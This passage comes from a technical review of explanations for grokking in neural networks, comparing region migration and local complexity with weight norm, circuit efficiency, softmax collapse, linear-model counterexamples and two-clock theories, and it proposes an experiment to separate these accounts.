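The delay was also less evident in language models. In Pythia 1.4B, the change came relatively early in pretraining. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the much larger dataset makes the change happen earlier, as more digits did for MNIST. A delay is also harder to define for such a model, because the model never fits its training text completely.

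### Cause, precursor or description

Humayun and colleagues claim that grokking occurs because the network becomes linear around its training points. Their evidence is that the second descent in local complexity always came before the delayed generalization or robustness. That makes local complexity a useful early sign, but the descent could come first without causing either.

Within a region, we can calculate exactly what robustness requires. Let m be the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds a rival's at the input x, and let a be the vector of slopes of that difference. Changing every pixel by up to ε can lower the difference by at most ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. If all these changes stay within the region, the attack fails against that rival exactly when

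m > ε‖a‖₁.

Suppose a digit has 784 pixels, each with a slope of 0.01 or −0.01, and m is 0.2. With ε = 0.03, the attack can lower the difference by 0.235, which is more than m, so it succeeds. If the slopes were half as large, it could lower the difference by only 0.118 and would fail. Robustness can therefore change without any region boundary moving. An attack can succeed even against a purely linear classifier, which has no region boundaries.

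Local complexity also covers a much smaller neighbourhood than the attacks do. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.03 moves the image a distance of 0.84, while the estimator usually reaches at most 0.005 from the image. A low count therefore doesn't show that an attack stays within one region. Humayun and colleagues did find similar curves with larger neighbourhoods, except in their shallowest network, where the second descent was visible only at the larger scale.

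This difference in scale could explain why local complexity falls first. If boundaries gradually move outwards from the data, they leave the estimator's tiny neighbourhood long before they leave the range of the attack. The drop in local complexity would then predict robustness because it reflects an early stage of the same movement.

The second descent and the gain in robustness may also reflect the same change in the function. If a network's output becomes nearly constant around each class and changes steeply only between classes, the network is robust near the data because the slopes there are small. Its region boundaries also gather near the decision boundary, because a piecewise affine function can change slope only at region boundaries.

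Fahradyan and colleagues' experiments with massive activations provide the strongest causal evidence, but zeroing those activations also lowered accuracy, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the boundaries. A more direct test would be to penalize local complexity early in training and check whether robustness appears earlier at the same accuracy and with the same slopes.

### A theory of local complexity

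Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove inequalities that connect boundaries near the data with other properties of a network. They define local complexity differently, as the expected area of boundary per unit of volume around a point, averaged over the data. The expectation is over random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which they add to every bias so that each boundary shifts slightly.

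For a neuron that switches where z(x) = β, the contribution at x is approximately

‖∇z(x)‖ · ρ(z(x)),

where ρ is the density of a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation σ. A neuron that cannot affect the output at x contributes nothing. For example, with one input, z = 2x, β = 0 and σ = 0.05, the contribution is 16 at the boundary itself and only 0.005 at x = 0.1.

Unlike the count that Humayun and colleagues use, this measure depends on the scale of the weights. If we double the neuron's incoming weight and bias and halve its outgoing weight, the boundary and the function stay the same, but the contribution at the boundary doubles to 32. The measure can therefore fall without any boundary moving.

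One of the inequalities concerns the dimension of what a network represents. Patel and Montúfar define the local rank of a layer as the average rank of its Jacobian, which is the number of input directions that the layer still distinguishes near a data point. (The local rank of a generator, by contrast, weights each direction by its singular value.) If no layer has more than n neurons or stretches an input change by more than a factor of C, local complexity is at most

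(C√n / (√(2π)σ)) · (√r₁ + √r₂ + …),

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the local ranks of the layers. A network that keeps only a few directions therefore has few boundaries near its data, provided C stays moderate.

The published inequality has d, the number of inputs, in place of √n. One step of its proof fails for some networks with few inputs, such as a layer of 200 identical neurons with two inputs. When d is at least √n, as it is for MNIST, the published inequality is correct but looser than the one with √n.

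Patel and Montúfar tested this connection by training networks to predict two numbers from 100 correlated inputs. Across six versions of the task, local complexity and local rank fell together late in training, with correlations of 0.85, 0.96 and 0.99 in the second, third and fourth layers. On other datasets, local rank behaved in more complicated ways.

Another inequality relates local complexity to robustness. It uses local complexity to set an upper limit on what Patel and Montúfar call the total variation, the average length of the network's gradient over the data. Small gradients make a network harder to attack, and a count of boundaries doesn't measure them. The limit is also proportional to the steepest slope of the layers that follow, which can grow during training. Patel and Montúfar acknowledge that the inequality may not fully explain how local complexity and total variation change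 together.

The inequality is also weakest where it would be most useful, after region migration, when most neurons near the data should be far from their thresholds. It contains a constant proportional to exp(−η²/(2σ²)), where η is roughly how far the neurons' inputs may lie from their thresholds. At η = 5σ this factor is already below 0.000004, and the limit on the gradient becomes correspondingly loose. For example, a neuron that is always on by a wide margin adds almost nothing to local complexity but can pass on a slope of any size.

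The proof that small gradients rule out adversarial examples covers only networks with a single input. With many inputs, the average gradient over the data can be small even if the function is steep in a few directions near a given image.

Patel and Montúfar independently reproduced the main finding on 1,000 MNIST digits, using a network with four layers of 200 neurons and initial weights twice as large as usual. Local complexity and total variation fell late in training as adversarial accuracy rose. With initial weights of the usual size, robustness still rose as local complexity fell, but the link with total variation was less clear.

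They also show that small weights limit local complexity, because a neuron's gradient is a product of weight matrices and switches. In their experiments, networks with stronger weight decay typically ended up with lower local complexity. This does not settle the disagreement about how weight decay affects when local complexity falls.

### Why the boundaries stop where they do

Humayun and colleagues argue from approximation theory that region boundaries should gather near the decision boundary. A free-knot spline should put most of its breakpoints where its target bends most. An ideal classifier bends only at the decision boundary, because it is constant within each class and changes abruptly between classes.

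The training loss measures errors only at the training points, so the argument needs another reason why training would produce the arrangement of boundaries that approximates the ideal classifier.

Fahradyan and colleagues observed that, in their MNIST network, digits of the same class had their largest activations in the same positions, while different classes had them in different positions. This may help to explain where the boundaries lie. They infer that the network sends each class into its own part of the space, away from the boundaries, so the boundaries accumulate between the classes.

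The argument from approximation theory also implies that a network without a decision boundary has no such place for its region boundaries to gather. Reinforcement learning offers a partial check. A network called a policy receives the state of a system, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot, and returns an action. In continuous control, the action is a list of numbers rather than a class, so the policy has no decision boundary.

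Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the linear regions of reinforcement learning policies on four simulated movement tasks. They trained 18 network designs with 32 to 192 neurons, using proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm. To measure the density of regions, they joined the successive states of an episode with straight segments and counted exactly how often this path crossed a region boundary. They then divided the count by the path's length and the number of neurons.

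Region density was expected to rise strongly in states that the policy visits often, because smaller regions allow finer control. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, density along a fixed path taken by the final policy rose by only about 50% during training. Density along the current policy's own path fell during training, because path length grew faster than the number of region boundaries crossed.

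The fixed path shows how boundaries move relative to the same states. Boundaries became somewhat denser along it, whereas their density falls around digits in the second descent. Patel and Montúfar cite this work for a decrease in density, but that decrease appears only along the changing paths. The moderate rise along the fixed path is compatible with the argument from approximation theory, but it is not a strong test because the policies were small and Cohan and colleagues did not continue training for long after the policies had learned their tasks.

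None of this explains why boundaries first gather around the data and move away so late, and Humayun and colleagues say they don't know. Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity changes little in a network with one hidden layer while its weights stay close to their initial values, so a long period of small weight changes would delay the boundaries' move away from the data. They describe the full dynamics of local complexity during training as an open problem.

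## Other explanations of delayed generalization

Most explanations of grokking do not involve regions. Each must identify something that keeps changing after a network fits its training data. If that change causes the delay, speeding it up or slowing it down should make the network generalize earlier or later.

### The circuit for modular addition

Researchers first saw grokking in networks that learned modular arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers perform modular addition. The network places the numbers around a circle and turns addition into rotation. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network computes the rotation with trigonometric identities such as

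cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)),

where w sets how often the numbers wrap around the circle. It uses several such frequencies at once, so this mechanism is called a Fourier circuit.

Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. These phases differ from the three phases of local complexity. The generalizing circuit strengthens gradually while test accuracy is still poor. During cleanup, the network removes the components that memorized the training examples. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that test accuracy jumps at this stage because these components had been overriding the circuit's answers.

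Removing individual frequencies confirmed that the networks rely on the circuit, but did not explain why it takes so long to dominate. Later work found that the circuit is less universal than it first seemed. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), other training settings produce different circuits, and the number of frequencies is between three and eight in the original transformers but about half the modulus in some fully connected networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the Fourier features of two-layer networks to a lottery ticket mechanism, in which random starting weights give some features a head start. The circuit is still the best description of what these networks learn, but it is specific to this kind of task.

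### Weight norm

*Omnigrok* (2022), which produced grokking on MNIST by enlarging the initial weights, explains the delay by the length of the weight vector. Many large weight vectors fit the training data, but test loss is low only in a band of intermediate lengths. A network that starts with large weights fits the training data while its weight vector is still too long, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the vector until its length falls within the band.

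This account predicts that larger initial weights lengthen the delay, and increasing them can induce grokking in tasks that don't normally show it. However, the account is weaker as a general explanation. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) reviews experiments by Kumar and colleagues in which grokking occurred under ordinary gradient descent with no weight decay, so a shrinking norm is not necessary. Leon also describes an optimizer by Zhang and colleagues that removes most of the delay without constraining the norm.

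### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) combines the two earlier ideas. It calls a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. A memorizing circuit has to store every training example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, but a generalizing circuit does not. Above some critical number of examples, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

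The account predicted that a network that already generalizes would go back to memorizing if it continued training on a dataset smaller than the critical size, an effect called ungrokking. In experiments on modular arithmetic and permutations, test accuracy did fall, often to nearly 0%. The account also predicted partial generalization near the critical size, and one network reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples.

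Networks that had already generalized kept about 70% accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples, so the critical size is not a single number. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* suggests that training can first find a less efficient version of the generalizing circuit. These experiments are good evidence that efficiency affects which solution a network ends up with. They provide less evidence about timing, and the account can't explain grokking that happens without weight decay or some other pressure towards small weights.

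### From fixed to learned features

Kumar and colleagues (2023) attribute the delay to a change in how the network learns. While the weights of a wide network stay close to their initial values, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. It can fit the training data using those features even if they suit the task poorly. It generalizes only after the weights have moved far enough to create better features.

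The delay should therefore depend on how well the initial features match the task and how quickly they change. As Leon describes it, the account also requires a training set of intermediate size, large enough for the network to learn useful features eventually but small enough for it to memorize the examples first.

The change of regime remains a popular explanation for grokking. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) note in *To Grok Grokking* that many experiments support it, but that nobody has rigorously proved that the change produces grokking. Their experiments include a network that groks with fixed features.

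### When softmax stops training

Prieto and colleagues (2025) study why grokking often fails to appear without weight decay. Xu and colleagues summarize the answer as "softmax collapse", a rounding failure. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example is log(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the correct class's score minus the other class's. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e⁻¹⁷ rounds to exactly 1. Once g reaches 17, the computed loss is therefore zero, and training on the example no longer raises the correct class's score.

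A network can reach this point by scaling up its scores, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Weight decay limits this growth. Some of the evidence that grokking needs small weights may therefore show only that training has to continue after the data are fitted.

Prieto and colleagues proposed a more stable version of softmax and an optimizer that removes the part of each gradient parallel to the weights. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, switched on what they describe as this optimizer at random points late in training, and their networks generalized, on average, 39 to 77 passes after the switch. But they also describe the method as adding large constants to the loss, which would leave the exact gradient unchanged, so it is unclear what caused the jump in generalization.

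### Grokking with a single region

A linear model applies one affine map to every input. It has a single region and no boundaries, so region migration cannot occur. Grokking in such a model is therefore the strongest counterexample to the claim that region migration is a general cause of delayed generalization.

A model with two weights should learn to output zero from a single training example, x = (1, 0). The second weight doesn't affect the training error. With learning rate 0.1 and weight decay λ = 0.001, each step of gradient descent multiplies the first weight by 0.8999 and the second by 0.9999. If both weights start at 1, the squared training error falls below 0.01 after 22 steps. On new inputs whose two coordinates vary independently with variance 1, the average squared error is the sum of the two squared weights, which takes 23,025 steps to fall below 0.01. Halving λ roughly doubles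 this time but barely changes the time to fit the training example.

Xu and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression with more weights than training examples. The training data determine the weights along only some directions in weight space, and gradient descent learns these quickly. Only weight decay removes the error in the remaining directions, so when the weight decay coefficient λ is small, the delay grows in proportion to 1/λ. With 1,000 weights, 100 examples, learning rate 1 and λ = 0.0001, their formula implies that the test error can't fall below 0.01 before about 12,000 steps. In their experiments, the delay changed with weight decay as the theory predicts.

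Delayed generalization can occur without weight decay when there are more training examples than weights. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, solved this case for inputs drawn from a normal distribution. A random training set varies less in some directions than in others. Errors in a direction with little variation hardly affect the training loss, so gradient descent corrects them slowly, but they still add to the loss on new inputs.

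For example, suppose the training inputs have variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, while the test inputs have variance 1 in both. If both weights start with an error of 1, the training loss falls to 0.01 after about 1.8/η steps, where η is the learning rate, and the test loss falls to 0.01 after about 115/η steps.

For d inputs and N training examples, with r = d/N below 1, Levi and colleagues estimate the delay as

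log(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

With 1,000 inputs and η = 0.01, this gives about 41 steps for 10,000 examples but about 56,000 steps for 1,111 examples. A prediction counts as correct when its error is below a chosen threshold, so accuracy can jump while the loss falls smoothly. According to the paper, the jump in this model is an artifact of how accuracy is defined, not a change from memorization to understanding. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) also reports grokking that requires neither regularization nor rounding errors.

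Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs. The similarity measure used for this comparison is a smooth function, so these models have no affine regions. In one task, only 3 of 40 inputs determined the answer and the other 37 were random. The training objective was the sum of an error term and a complexity term, and grokking disappeared when Miller and colleagues removed the complexity term. They propose that the model first finds a complicated solution that fits the data, then moves slowly towards a simpler one.

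Their linear regression example is less useful as a counterexample. It uses x, x², x³ and sin(100x) as features, so its output is not an affine function of x, and it showed a clear delay only with unusual initial weights. The models in Levi et al. and Xu et al. use the raw inputs.

### What the counterexamples refute

These results show that grokking does not always require region migration. Migration may still contribute in deep classifiers, where boundaries do move and a delay could have more than one cause.

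A ReLU network can also grok while its boundaries stay in place. Xu and colleagues trained only the output weights of a network with 10,000 hidden neurons. The hidden weights kept their random initial values, so the boundaries could not move and local complexity could not change. The network still fitted its 100 training examples long before it generalized, and weaker weight decay made the delay longer. Because the hidden features were fixed too, the experiment is also a counterexample to the claim that grokking always requires learned features.

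Delayed robustness can arise in the same way. In the example with two weights, changing the second input by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1 at first but by only 0.01 after 23,025 steps, because the model's slope with respect to that input has shrunk.

The weight decay mechanism can't explain every case in deep networks, because Fahradyan and colleagues saw delayed robustness in networks trained without weight decay. Slow learning in directions with little variation could contribute to the delay in those networks, but the linear theory does not predict how deep networks behave once their features change.

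### The linear mapping number

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, explain grokking by a fall in the number of different linear computations a network uses. They measure this with the linear mapping number, which generalizes region counting to networks with any activation function. de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, describe the calculation:

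1. Choose a set of input samples and make a table with one row and one column for each sample.
2. For each pair of samples, enter a number based on a squared correlation coefficient. It is close to 1 if the samples are strongly linearly related and close to 0 if they are not.
3. Compute the sizes of the table's eigenvalues and divide each by their sum, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on.
4. The linear mapping number is 2 to the power of −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₂ log₂ p₂ − ….

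The linear mapping number uses the same entropy formula as local rank but applies it to samples instead of directions. Suppose four samples form two pairs, with matrix entries of 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. The eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the linear mapping number is 2. If three samples belong to one group and one to the other, the nonzero eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and the number falls to 1.75, although there are still two groups. The number is therefore an effective count of linear maps, with more weight given to maps that cover more samples.

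Local complexity instead counts neurons whose boundaries cross a small neighbourhood of one point. If boundaries move away from the training data without disappearing, local complexity near the data falls, but the linear mapping number over a broad set of samples may not change. The linear mapping number is less closely related to local complexity summed over the whole input space than de Mello Koch and Ghosh suggest, because the two quantities weight regions differently.

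Liu and colleagues found that test loss was linearly related to the linear mapping number while networks compressed, but had a more complicated relation with weight norm. A network learning XOR also switched between two generalizing solutions, and this switch was visible in the linear mapping number but not in the weight norm. The linear mapping number is therefore useful for following training, but its correlation with test loss can't show that compression causes generalization. Linear models are again a counterexample, because their linear mapping number should be 1 throughout training.

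### Fitting first, simplifying later

de Mello Koch and Ghosh propose that all deep learning has a fast fitting phase followed by a slow compression phase. They trained transformers with GELU activations on division modulo 96 and on combining permutations of five objects, with weight decay set to zero. In the division task, the training error almost vanished after about 5,000 steps, but the network generalized only after about 100,000.

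One study compared delayed generalization with two other signs of compression and found that all three occurred at similar times. One sign was double descent, in which test loss rose and then fell again. The other was a rise and then a fall in the mutual information between the inputs and the hidden neurons, which measures how much a neuron's output reveals about the input.

Agreement between test accuracy and test loss is weak evidence for a common cause, since both measure performance on the same examples. Mutual information is a more independent measure, but its value depends on how the outputs are binned. The experiments also did not vary the speed of compression to test whether the delay changed.

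*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) formalizes a similar idea for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no activation functions between them. The two clocks are the time the network takes to fit its training labels and the time the product of these matrices takes to become simple.

Fitting is fast if the gaps between correct and incorrect scores keep growing at a constant rate, because the loss then falls by the same factor in each equal interval of time. This condition fails when ordinary gradient descent trains a one-layer, two-class classifier on a single example, where the loss falls only as 1/t in training time t.

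The simplification clock is slow because it depends on weight decay. In a network with L layers, weight decay acts on the combined matrix as a penalty on

s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are its singular values. With four layers, the singular values 1 and 1 have a penalty of 2, while 2 and 0 have a penalty of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours matrices that use few directions. Under a further condition on the last stage of training, Tan and colleagues prove that the time needed grows as a power of the required precision, much faster than the logarithmic growth of the fitting clock.

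Tan and colleagues' result applies to a ReLU network only during periods when the activation pattern of every training example stays fixed. The network is then linear in its active parts on those examples. They don't prove that training reaches such a period, and they use experiments with ReLU networks on modular addition only as qualitative support.

This reduction could happen at the same time as region migration. A boundary can move away from a digit, for example from a distance of 0.001 to 0.1, without crossing it, so the digit keeps its activation pattern while the local complexity around it falls. The theory does not show which of the two processes improves generalization.

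### Low-loss regions of weight space

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation in which a region is a set of network weights rather than a set of inputs. One region contains all the weights that give a low training loss, and another contains all those that give a low loss on held-out data. In this explanation, grokking happens when training enters the first region early and reaches its overlap with the second much later.

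They tested this by changing how they divided the 9,409 sums modulo 97 into training and held-out data. Training on a random half of the sums produced grokking. They then kept each sum and its mirror image, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, in the same half. With the same network and training settings, accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low in ten runs. Grokking gradually returned as they reduced the share of mirrored pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%.

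The experiment helps test older explanations of grokking. The training set was the same size in both cases, so size alone can't determine whether grokking occurs. Slingshots, sudden spikes in training loss that some researchers had linked to grokking, still appeared in the runs that never generalized. In those runs, some Fourier frequencies also became stronger than others, though much less clearly than in the runs that grokked.

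A simpler explanation is that the second split contains less information. If we ignore the order of the two numbers, there are 4,753 different sums. A random half of the 9,409 ordered sums covers about 3,540 of these, while the mirrored split covers only about 2,377. A critical training set size would still explain the result if we measured size in different sums instead of examples. Tian and colleagues also conclude that the amount of useful information matters more than the number of examples.

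Their central claim is also close to a restatement of the phenomenon. If every set of weights with low training loss also had low loss on held-out data, a network could not fit the training data without generalizing. Misalignment between the two losses is therefore necessary by definition, but it doesn't explain how long the delay lasts. They estimate alignment indirectly, by varying learning rate and weight decay and classifying the outcome of each run. As they enlarged the dataset, runs that only memorized disappeared, but none of the runs in this test grokked, so they could not tell whether better alignment shortens the delay.

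### An experiment to separate the accounts

To test whether region boundaries cause the delay, we would have to change local complexity while holding weight norm and training loss fixed. We could make two copies of a network just after it has fitted its data, then push boundaries away from the training examples in one of them. If we moved only the biases and rejected any change that altered the training loss, both copies would resume training with the same weight matrices and training loss. Their gradients would differ, so their weight norms and training losses could diverge later. We would therefore have to record both quantities throughout training and compare only runs in which they stayed close.

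| Explanation | Expected effect on the delay |
|---|---|
| Region migration | shorter |
| Weight norm | none |
| Circuit efficiency | none, unless the generalizing circuit also becomes stronger |
| Learned features | none, unless the features also improve |
| Two clocks | none, unless the network also uses fewer directions |

The exceptions matter because moving boundaries changes what the hidden layers compute. Researchers would need to measure these other quantities and lower local complexity in more than one way. They should also keep boundaries near the data to see whether the delay grows. Batch normalization does something similar and can prevent delayed robustness, but it also changes the scale of every layer.

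Humayun and colleagues, Patel and Montúfar, and Fahradyan and colleagues do not report this experiment, and it is unclear whether anyone else has done it. The closest example is work by Han and colleagues (2025), described by Leon, on two other quantities: neural collapse, in which examples of the same class converge to the same hidden vector, and relative flatness, which measures how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly. Suppressing neural collapse did not stop networks from generalizing. Preventing flat solutions delayed generalization, including in some settings where there would otherwise have been no delay.
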